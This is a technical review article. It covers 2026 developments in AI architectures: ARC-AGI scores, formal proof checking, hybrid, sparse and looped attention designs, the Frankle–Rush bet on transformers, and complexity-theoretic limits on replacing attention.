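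At the opposite extreme, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents AlexNot, which searches for programs without any neural network. The table compares these systems with large language models, using ARC Prize's figures for all except AlexNot. ARC Prize keeps the "hidden" puzzles unpublished. The developers reported the scores on public puzzles themselves.

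| Approach | System | Test | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search without a network | AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.3% | Under $0.01 |
| Program search with a language model | Eric Pang's system | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | 26.0% | $476 |
| Small recursive model | HRM (27 million parameters) | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | 2.0% | $201 |
| Small recursive model | TRM (7 million parameters) | ARC-AGI-2, public | 7.8% | $252 |
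| Large language model | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | 95.8% | Not listed |
| Language model that writes the game's rules as a program | baseline1 | ARC-AGI-3, public | 99.0% | $400 |
| Large language model, written notes only | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, hidden | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Large language model, hidden reasoning preserved | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, hidden | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Large language models have the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 by a wide margin, but AlexNot needs only 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle. Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.5%. The neural system's winning score was 24%, though possibly on a different set of hidden puzzles.

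The recursive models' results may owe little to recursion. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde spent 67 cents training a small ordinary transformer from scratch on the puzzles' worked examples. The model matched TRM and its predecessor HRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, also close to TRM's score.

Cheap systems then improved sharply in the 2026 ARC Prize contest, whose entries must run without internet access and so can't call commercial models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from 24% the year before. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* put the compute budget for contest entries at $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation during the test, but doesn't say how much Chen's system relied on either. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track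 with 72.56%. Its entry for a midsummer prize was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python.

Schema, software that controls how a language model plays ARC-AGI-3, provides the clearest measure of what a symbolic component can add. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model groups coloured squares into objects, then writes a program that predicts how each action will change them. Schema tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises the program to correct any mismatch. The model then plans its moves by simulating them in the program.

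GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 95.4% with Schema. The second score is somewhat inflated because the team replayed weak games at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. Even so, most of the 82-point difference probably comes from the explicit program and the testing.

In September, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on hidden games in a setup that kept its reasoning from one move to the next but did not let it run code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the notes it wrote in the more restricted setup were symbolic, with a shorthand it invented for positions, lengths and planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

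Explicit symbols seem useful, as Marcus and Chollet expected, but a strong language model can produce them without a researcher designing the combination. Purpose-built systems may still be much cheaper. The $400 run in the table cost about 2% as much as GPT-6 Astra's best run, although the games were different and the developers could study the public ones in advance.

These results also weaken the claim that networks can't handle unfamiliar rules. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September. But developers may have trained their models on similar games, and ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

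### What Lean contributed to the 2026 proofs

Companies now routinely give language models code interpreters and other symbolic tools. In May, Marcus (2026) called this trend "absolute vindication". The essay in Infinite Faculty disagrees, comparing the tools to a mathematician's algebra software, which is useful for calculating and checking but isn't where the ideas come from. The major proofs of 2026 allow a more specific test of these views, because in some cases we know when the checker was used.

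OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, under a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 agents found the argument 88 hours after the first agents started. After the discovery, GPT-6 Astra, a different and less capable model, took 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean and verify it.

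The agents could run code during the search, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them used Lean. But language models did at least part of the sorting that Lean did in AlphaProof. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to others.

*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, describes how Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on related equations, used Lean to decide what to publish. They released three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back another because its verification hadn't finished. Fortnow adds that mathematicians can now also use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation.

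A general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. The counterexample is an equation short enough to fit in a tweet, and a routine calculation confirms it, so it hardly needed a proof assistant. The model may have tested candidates with algebra software, but the mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to find this one.

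The published evidence suggests that Lean verified the Navier–Stokes proof but did not discover it. One practical reason to find an argument informally first is that formal proofs can be far longer than human ones. A commenter on Fortnow's post estimates that they are around 1,000 times as long for some results about Turing machines.

Symbolic checkers may have contributed more during training, which outsiders can't see. Developers often reward models for answers that a program can verify, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof. If OpenAI's model got its skill from millions of machine-checked attempts, the checker contributed a good deal to the result even if it wasn't used during those 88 hours. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with and without formally checked proofs and comparing the two versions' informal mathematics.

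The rest of the dispute is mostly about definitions. Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church". Srinivas (2026), a researcher writing on the Lean community's forum, considers a language model that writes Python to do a task already "explicitly symbolic". By that standard, nearly every leading model is neurosymbolic and Marcus has won the argument, although the systems that support his case are transformers that call on tools. If the term requires a symbolic component that directs the search, AlphaProof qualifies but the Navier–Stokes system, as OpenAI describes it, does not.

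In a 2022 article, Fortnow mentioned combining machine learning with symbolic mathematical tools as a possibility, but thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves. But in January, Srinivas reported that his group had solved an open problem with a logic solver after language models had proved of little use.

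### Tasks without a reliable checker

Mathematics suits these systems because Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof. It is more likely that someone translates the theorem into Lean incorrectly, so the proof is valid but proves a different statement.

Most checks are weaker. In the ARC-style puzzle above, mirroring passed Example 1 but was wrong. Suppose the network that is right 1% of the time has a checker that also passes 1% of wrong answers. Of 500 attempts, about five are right and pass, and about five are wrong and pass, so half the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts don't lower that share, because both numbers grow at the same rate. If the network is right only once in 10,000 attempts, about 99% of the accepted answers are wrong.

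Some practical work allows exact checks. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent, that a smart contract (a self-executing agreement in code) limits its owner's liability, or that a critical algorithm is correct. He thinks these tasks are easier than formalising research mathematics, and estimates that AI has cut the cost of formal proof by a factor of about 10,000. Someone still has to state the requirement properly, since a consistent security policy can let in the wrong people.

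Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee a solution. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, and some of the main results came with Lean proofs. But the system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

The outcome of a business strategy or a medical treatment plan may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether it was good. Some results in AI research can be checked sooner. A program can measure in seconds whether new code runs faster, and a small training run can show within a day whether a new kind of layer lowers the loss. But finding out whether the layer would still help with 1,000 times as much compute may require a training run of that size.

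## The case that transformers will absorb their rivals

Transformers already use many of the challengers' best ideas. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses recurrent-style layers in three quarters of its text network, DiffusionGemma fills in blanks with the same backbone as ordinary Gemma 4, and GPT-6 Astra writes its own symbolic rules when it plays the ARC games. Someone who expects transformers to last can therefore accept most of the evidence for the challengers and still argue that transformers will keep absorbing whatever works in rival designs and never be replaced.

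The structure of a transformer makes it easy to absorb rival designs. Each layer takes in one vector per token and returns a vector of the same length for each. Any component that does the same can replace an attention layer, and the developer can keep everything else, including the mixture of experts, the training data and the software that serves users. A rival design used as a component therefore has to outperform only the attention layer it replaces, not the whole system.

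Existing tools and hardware add to the transformer's advantage. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, had already bet against the transformer, but in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022) he explained why it might stay ahead. Because transformers work, chip designers build for them, which makes transformers easier to scale and other designs harder to explore. Very large training runs also take years to prepare, so Rush doubted that many laboratories would risk a major design change in one.

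### Hybrid models

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is a hybrid that repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several other released families. Kimi Linear inserts attention layers at regular intervals among its Kimi Delta Attention layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H combines Mamba-2 with a few attention layers, some unevenly spaced. Zamba2 is also mostly Mamba-2, but reuses the same transformer blocks at several points in the stack.

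In the earlier 48-layer memory example, Qwen3.5's pattern would leave 12 layers with a KV cache, so a million tokens would take about 49 gigabytes instead of 197.

The best evidence that this saving need not reduce quality comes from comparisons in which developers train a hybrid and a transformer of similar size on the same data. Kimi Linear outperformed full attention in Moonshot's tests, and a Mamba-3 hybrid beat a pure transformer at extracting facts from documents. However, the Mamba-3 models had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the Chinese developer MiniMax found that a hybrid's weaknesses can appear later.

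### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax adopted a hybrid early. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model alternated full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and long documents. MiniMax's smaller hybrids had given the same result.

Sun, the head of pre-training for MiniMax's next major model, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid turned out to be clearly worse at a larger scale at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine several facts. Older tests could miss such a weakness. If a model retrieves each fact correctly 95% of the time, it gets 95% on questions that need one fact but only 77% on questions that need five.

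MiniMax then designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun could not tell whether the match would hold at a larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses nobody had tested for. Harder tasks also require much more computing power to distinguish a real difference from noise. Sun notes the irony, since developers want efficient attention because computing power is limited.

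MiniMax-M2, which followed in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report, explains that MiniMax found no efficient variant that reliably matched full attention in production.

The report gives scores for a sliding-window hybrid but not for the old Lightning hybrid. In a sliding-window hybrid, such as Trinity Large, some layers attend only to recent tokens. The table shows selected results at M2's size.

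| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Word extraction from 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Word extraction from 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation using material in the prompt (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Software repair, after fine-tuning (SWE-verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
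| Telecom support, after fine-tuning (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Retail support, after fine-tuning (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

A developer who had stopped at 32,000 tokens would have seen almost no reason to prefer full attention.

Sliding windows have worked better for others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid that matched or beat full attention once a setting called an attention sink let each head learn to attend to almost nothing. Sun attributes MiniMax's problem to timing rather than to sinks. MiniMax first trained a model with full attention and converted it afterwards, when many heads had already learned to retrieve information from far back in the text, and further training could hardly change this. If Sun is right, the results in the table are stronger evidence against late conversion than against sliding windows.

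The Lightning hybrid's failure may also have been specific to its design. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains that each Lightning head forgets at a fixed rate, whereas Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention can adjust their forgetting to the text and overwrite old entries. Moonshot has since used Kimi Delta Attention in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, about 12 times the size of M2.

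MiniMax also had practical reasons to return to full attention. Linear attention was much more sensitive to low-precision storage, and it complicated prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. A KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so the server can reuse it up to any point, but a recurrent memory is one running summary, so the server has to save a copy at every point it may need to return to.

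Speculative decoding raises a similar difficulty. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects the third token, a transformer can delete the later cache entries, but a recurrent layer has to restore an earlier copy of its memory.

Sun thought all these problems were solvable. The problems are evidence that the transformer's tools gave it a lead, but not that attention is the better method.

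### Sparse attention and MiniMax-M3

MiniMax changed course again within months. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), a community article, reports that a company executive posted a diagram of a new attention mechanism on 26 May. MiniMax-M3, the model that used it, followed soon afterwards. M3 uses sparse attention rather than a recurrent memory that summarises the text. It keeps the keys and values of every token but reads only a few of them at each step.

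The difficulty is finding the useful tokens without computing full attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two branches. The index branch computes a small extra query and key for each token and uses them to give every earlier token a rough score. It divides the text into blocks and ranks each block by its highest-scoring token. The main branch then applies ordinary softmax attention to the tokens in the highest-ranked blocks.

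Suppose a layer can read two blocks, and one of them must be the block that contains the current token. The scores in the two earlier blocks are:

- Block A: 0.1, 2.4, 0.2
- Block B: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9

The layer picks block A because of the 2.4, even though block B has the higher average. This way, the layer can attend to a single important number in an otherwise unimportant paragraph.

The deployed version divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and reads 16 of them, which is at most 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. The model selects blocks separately for each token, in each layer, and for each group of heads that share keys and values. Selecting blocks this way is the main advantage over a sliding window, which can't reach anything outside its range, however important.

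Ordinary training can't teach the index branch which blocks to choose. A slight change in a score usually leaves the same 16 blocks at the top, so the prediction error doesn't change and gradient descent has no signal to follow. Lai and colleagues instead train the index branch to imitate the main branch's attention weights. Both branches use full attention during the first steps of training, so that the model doesn't start by choosing blocks at random.

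A 109-billion-parameter network using the method, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, performed about as well as a version with full attention. With a million tokens of context, it processed the prompt 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

The index branch still has to look at every earlier token, so the quadratic term becomes smaller but doesn't disappear. For a text of N tokens, with H query heads in g groups and vectors of length d in both branches, the paper's formulas for the arithmetic in one layer become:

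Full attention: 2HdN²

Sparse attention: gdN² + 4HdN × 2,048

With 64 query heads in four groups, sparse attention needs about 6.4 times less arithmetic than full attention at 32,768 tokens and 28.4 times less at 1,048,576. The second figure matches the reduction that Lai and colleagues report at a million tokens. At that length, the index branch accounts for 89% of the remaining arithmetic. The reduction can't exceed a factor of 32, because for very long texts the arithmetic in both methods grows with the square of the number of tokens.

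MiniMax says its M3 model has about 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. In its launch post, MiniMax reported that M3 needs a twentieth of the previous model's compute per token with a million tokens of context, and that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities". That wording allows for exceptions, and multi-hop reasoning over very long texts would be the obvious place to look for them.

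*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares M3's method with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which also scores every token but selects individual tokens instead of blocks. Some other designs shorten the scan. One of them, QSA, pools neighbouring keys before scoring them. Pooling 16 keys at a time would leave a sixteenth as many entries to scan, though the total work would still grow with the square of the sequence length.

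The start-up Subquadratic claims that its model SubQ avoids quadratic growth entirely, but outsiders have doubted this. A model that doesn't scan every token has to rely on some summary of the parts it skips, and the summary may omit details it needs. A convincing test would compare SubQ with a full-attention model trained on the same data, using tasks that combine many facts from a long text. Such tasks would be harder than the tests MiniMax's first hybrid passed.

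MiniMax's history favours absorption, since the company tried a partly recurrent design and ended up with a modified form of softmax attention. But Moonshot and Alibaba moved towards recurrence over the same period. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention in its remaining attention layers, so recurrence and sparse attention can evidently work together.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once for each token. Like a recurrent model, it applies the same weights repeatedly, but through the depth of the network instead of along the text. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019, and the tiny recursive models that solve ARC puzzles are an extreme version of it.

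Looping saves parameters but not compute. A 12-layer network that runs every layer twice stores 12 layers but does roughly the work of 24. Many earlier studies compared such a network with an ordinary 12-layer one, which gave the looped model an unfair advantage. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that loops four times, should have been compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

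When researchers held compute fixed, looped models often did worse than models without looping. *SMELT* (2026), a project by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, cites a study in which r passes through a block were worth only r^0.46 separate blocks. By that formula, two passes use as much compute as two separate blocks but provide the benefit of about 1.4. But that study's looped models also had fewer parameters, which may explain some of the gap.

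The SMELT team matched looped and ordinary models on compute per token, total parameters and KV cache at the same time. In one example, the ordinary model had 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model ran its middle six layers twice, making 18 layer runs. To offset the extra runs, the team shortened the vectors to 1,056 numbers, then raised the experts to 288 per layer to restore the lost parameters. The looped model had 0.4% more parameters and used 2.9% more compute per token than the ordinary model.

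The team trained 16 pairs of models, covering four sizes and four levels of sparsity, and compared each pair after six different amounts of training, for a total of 96 matched comparisons. The largest models had 54 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors, and used about 1.6 billion of them for each token.

The looped models had a lower loss at every size and sparsity. They also did better in all 96 comparisons on a test of completing answers, and in 83 of 96 on a broader set of benchmarks. But results from the same training run tend to be correlated, so the evidence is closer to 16 independent comparisons than to 96.

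Within the range of compute tested, looping saved between 6.8% and 18.0% of training compute (compute-equivalent gains of about 1.07 and 1.22), with larger savings at the larger budget. The estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the 18.0% figure runs from 8% to 28%.

Two passes worked better than three or four in the smaller experiments, because the team had to make the network narrower for each extra pass. The team also trained the models on sequences of only 4,096 tokens.

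Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Loopie, a looped model of 20 billion parameters that uses 2 billion for each token. They started from an ordinary network with 48 layers, halved the layers to 24, and ran each one twice in a row. This reduced the memory needed during training, so each chip could process twice as many examples at once and work more efficiently. The team used the gain to train a larger network of 27 layers, each run twice, sized so that a training step took the same time as before.

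Loopie beat the ordinary model in these comparisons, but they held time equal, which is an easier test than holding arithmetic equal. By the paper's estimate, Loopie's layers do about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token. Time is arguably the right measure for a lab that rents chips by the hour. But the extra efficiency depends on memory limits during training, so a lab with more memory per chip might gain less. Serving the finished model would also still require the extra arithmetic.

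A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a short test can favour the wrong design. Gao and colleagues compared running each layer twice in a row with running the whole stack and then repeating it. Repeating the whole stack scored slightly higher on benchmarks until about 1.2 trillion training tokens, when repeating each layer overtook it.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Rush that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Rush had been impressed by S4, a state-space model that Albert Gu developed before Mamba, and was dismayed by how little had changed since 2017. He told Potts that code written for the first transformers would look much like current code.

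By October 2022, Rush already expected to lose his bet with Frankle, mainly because of the cost of large training runs. He said the bet was about the sociology of science as well as language processing. Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count as a different architecture. Rush wasn't sure it would if most of the network still consisted of attention, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

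Less than four weeks before the deadline, Frankle looks likely to win. In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland posted nearly the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, under the title *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. That October, 13 forecasters gave the transformer a 72% chance. The forecast had risen to 90% by February 2025 and to 98%, from 19 forecasters, by November 2025.

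The odds have been lower on Manifold, a play-money market. Its question *Is attention all you need?*, which follows the wager itself, stood at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One trader had stopped betting against transformers because research seemed to be shifting from new architectures to reinforcement learning. The gap between the sites may reflect doubts about the definition, or just the small number of participants.

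The rules leave several cases open. Another trader reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts, and said Rush would count them as transformers if the experts were transformers. Someone also asked about Jamba, which mixes attention with Mamba layers. A trader betting on the transformer replied that it would count, but the exchange doesn't show whether Rush or Frankle agreed.

### When a hybrid stops being a transformer

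Other forecasts define the transformer more explicitly. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which asks about the first AI with general human-level ability, counts a model as a transformer if it moves information between tokens mainly through attention, including linear attention. By this rule, even the 69 recurrent-style layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro count as transformer layers. Mamba-2 might count too, because its update is linear attention with forgetting. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, however, a trader had to ask whether Mamba was a transformer.

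The verdict on the same model can change with each reasonable definition:

| Definition of a transformer | MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mamba-3 without attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer attends to all earlier tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Most layers use softmax attention | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Most layers use softmax or linear attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
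| At least one layer uses softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The models' internal behaviour doesn't give a sharp boundary either. Su and colleagues studied massive activations, a few numbers in the token vectors that are far larger than the rest. In an ordinary transformer, these stay large through most of the middle layers. In hybrids, they peak just before each full attention layer and may shrink in between.

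In the team's Gated DeltaNet hybrids with 1.3 billion parameters, the layers between peaks retained on average 18% of the peak size when one layer in 12 used full attention, 27% when one in six did, and 78% when one in three did. A hybrid thus gradually becomes more like a transformer as it gains attention layers. The few attention layers also seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers deleted the four largest of these numbers at the input to each full attention layer, average accuracy fell by 22% to 64% of its normal value.

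If any model built by modifying a transformer counts as a transformer, the absorption view can't be proved wrong. Even if a purely recurrent model won, it would probably keep the same tokens, experts and training methods, and someone could call it a transformer with unusual attention. Under that definition, the view doesn't help predict which methods will work.

A more useful version of the claim would predict that the best public language models will still need at least a few layers of softmax attention. A leading model with only recurrent layers would refute it. So would a leading system that chose its actions with a world model and used a language model only to read instructions, since replacing layers in a transformer wouldn't produce such a system.

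Transformers also cannot absorb every rival's advantages. A hybrid, for example, gives up the fixed-size memory of a purely recurrent model. If buyers came to care most about a property that hybrids lose, a separate rival could still win.

Even the narrower prediction will be hard to check while the leading companies keep their designs secret, so Frankle and Rush may have to settle their wager without knowing how much attention the winning model uses.

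## Whether theory rules out a replacement for attention

No known theorem proves the prediction that the best models will keep some attention layers. Theorists have proved limits on recurrent models, transformers and mixtures of the two, but most of these proofs concern artificial tasks. Some also rest on unproved assumptions, one of which turned out to be false in October 2026.

### Counting the states of a memory

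Suppose a recurrent model reads three bits but has only two bits of memory. There are eight possible texts and four possible memory states, so at least two texts, perhaps 010 and 011, leave the memory in the same state. If a user then asks for the third bit, the model gives the same answer for both texts, which is wrong for one of them. For the same reason, it can't copy out every three-bit text. Writing out its reasoning doesn't help, because the information is already gone. Putting the question before the text helps, because the model then has to store only the bit the user asked for.

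*Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms* (Ye, 2026) gives a general version. The text lists n values, each a whole number from 1 to n, and the model must then recall one of them. There are nⁿ such lists, so the memory needs at least n log₂ n bits to distinguish them. A single attention layer can do the task with fairly small vectors, because the KV cache keeps every entry and the query only has to match the label of the right one.

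The 48-layer recurrent network in the earlier memory example is far from this limit. Its 50 megabytes of memory hold about 403 million bits, so the counting argument rules out only recalling lists of more than about 17 million entries. Real recurrent models fail at recall on much shorter texts, and Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest that these failures come more from training than from memory size.

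### Tracking swaps with a fixed number of layers

If five people each hold a ball of a different colour and a text reports a long series of swaps, a recurrent model can track who holds which ball only if it can update its memory suitably after each swap. The delta rule can do this if β, which designers usually keep between 0 and 1, is allowed to reach 2. For example, with β = 2, a value of zero and the key (1, −1)/√2, a memory of (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). Mamba-2 failed at the simpler task of telling an odd count from an even one.

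A transformer has to get through the whole series in a fixed number of layers. It can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the series. Forty swaps take six rounds and a thousand take ten. Whether a cleverer method could manage with a fixed number depends on an open question about two classes of problems:

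- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable (polynomial) size can solve with threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

Fixed-depth transformers stay within TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Combining rearrangements of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that if the constant-depth threshold circuits of TC⁰ could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Most theorists think that is impossible, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can track sequences of swaps of every length in one pass. A transformer can still track them by writing down who holds what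 after each swap, but this takes many more tokens.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained small models on series of 2 to 10 swaps and tested them on longer ones, without letting them write out intermediate steps. On 11 to 19 swaps, a seven-layer transformer got all five balls right 28.1% of the time, while a looped transformer that ran one layer once per swap did so 90.6% of the time. On 20 to 40 swaps, an ordinary 12-layer transformer scored 0% and the best looped model scored 35.1%. Both kinds failed almost completely beyond 40 swaps.

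The theorem doesn't explain the ordinary transformer's failure here. Twelve layers are in principle enough for the six rounds that 40 swaps require, so the model probably didn't learn a method that works on longer sequences.

### A task that suits hybrids

In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) combines counting and lookup in one task. The model reads a string of bits and then a position. It must output whether the number of 1s is odd, counting the bit at that position twice. For the string 1011 and position 2, the total is 3 + 0 = 3, so the answer is yes. For position 3, the total is 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is no.

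A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing any intermediate tokens. The Gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, tracks whether the count is odd, and the attention layers look up the bit. A fixed-depth transformer without recurrent layers has to write a number of intermediate tokens that grows as some power of the text's length. A purely recurrent model needs at least n − 1 bits of memory for a string of n bits, no matter how many intermediate tokens it writes.

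Steifer's proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption, but it applies only to models that store numbers at a fixed precision. Other researchers have built transformers that determine in one pass whether a count is odd or even, by letting the numbers that mark each position grow with the length of the text.

Hybrids also have limits. Ye considers a chain of L lookups, in which each answer helps determine where to look next. A network with L + 1 attention layers can follow the chain with fairly small vectors. A hybrid with L − 1 attention layers followed by linear-attention layers needs very large heads or vectors to do so, even if it has exponentially many linear-attention layers. For a hybrid with 12 attention layers, this limit would apply to chains of 13 or more lookups.

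This resembles the multi-hop weakness that MiniMax found in its first hybrid. But the theorem, as Ye states it, covers networks in which all the attention layers come first, while most released hybrids spread them throughout the network.

### Alman and Yu's quadratic barrier

The limits so far depend on the model's design. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2025) looked for a task that no fast model of any design can do. They represented each document as a list of 0s and 1s showing which of a set of keywords it contains. Given n documents, the model has to find the most or least similar pair. Similarity runs from 0, for documents with no keywords in common, to 1.

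Alman and Yu proved that a single attention layer, with small networks before and after it, can decide whether any pair among n documents is more similar than a set threshold, or whether any pair is less similar. This is plausible because attention already compares every pair. They also proved that, under a standard assumption, no method can do these tasks correctly on every input in time proportional to n^(2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. If that assumption holds, any model that always runs within such a time, whether a state-space model or an approximation to attention, must fail on some sets of documents.

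The theorem applies mainly to purely recurrent models and to networks in which every attention layer has a short window. It doesn't rule out large constant-factor savings, such as those from MiniMax's sparse attention, which still scans every pair of tokens. It also doesn't apply to a hybrid that keeps a few full attention layers, because the hybrid's total time is still quadratic.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

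Alman and Yu's result relied on an assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles called k-SAT. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering up to k alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false". A solver must decide whether some setting of the n variables satisfies every clause, and there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Under the strong version (SETH), as k grows, no method does much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

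SETH supports quadratic barriers through the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether a collection of lists of 0s and 1s contains two with no 1 in the same place. A formula can be turned into such lists by splitting its variables into two halves. Each setting of either half becomes a list with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting satisfies that clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula if their lists have no 1 in the same place. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives an example with three clauses, in which the settings with lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) together satisfy the formula, while those with lists (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both fail the first clause.

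Each half has N = 2^(n/2) settings. A method that found an orthogonal pair in N^(2−ε) steps would therefore solve the formula in 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which would contradict SETH.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes ETH, and therefore also SETH, which implies ETH. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in OpenAI's running time as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), for any fixed k. This refutes ETH because the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

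The algorithm makes no practical difference to solving such puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### What the bounds can rest on now

The refutation removes one reason to believe the quadratic barriers, but it doesn't make them false. SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which holds that no method finds an orthogonal pair in n^(2−ε) steps, even when each vector's length is only a constant times log n. The conjecture doesn't imply SETH. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), the conjecture is still open, and the new SAT algorithms are not known to give a faster method for orthogonal vectors.

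| Limit | What it rests on | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed-size memory can't look up items in arbitrarily long lists | Counting | Proved |
| Hybrids need fewer written steps on Steifer's task | Fixed-precision numbers, no unproved assumption | Proved |
| Fixed-depth transformers can't track five-object swaps in one pass | TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ | Assumption open, untouched by the refutation |
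| Finding the least similar documents takes quadratic time | Orthogonal vectors conjecture | Assumption open |
| Finding the exact most similar pair across two collections takes quadratic time | Orthogonal vectors conjecture | Assumption open |
| Other versions of the most-similar task take quadratic time | Stated under SETH | Probably transferable, but needs checking |
| Computing attention takes quadratic time when head width grows with the text | Orthogonal vectors conjecture | Assumption open |

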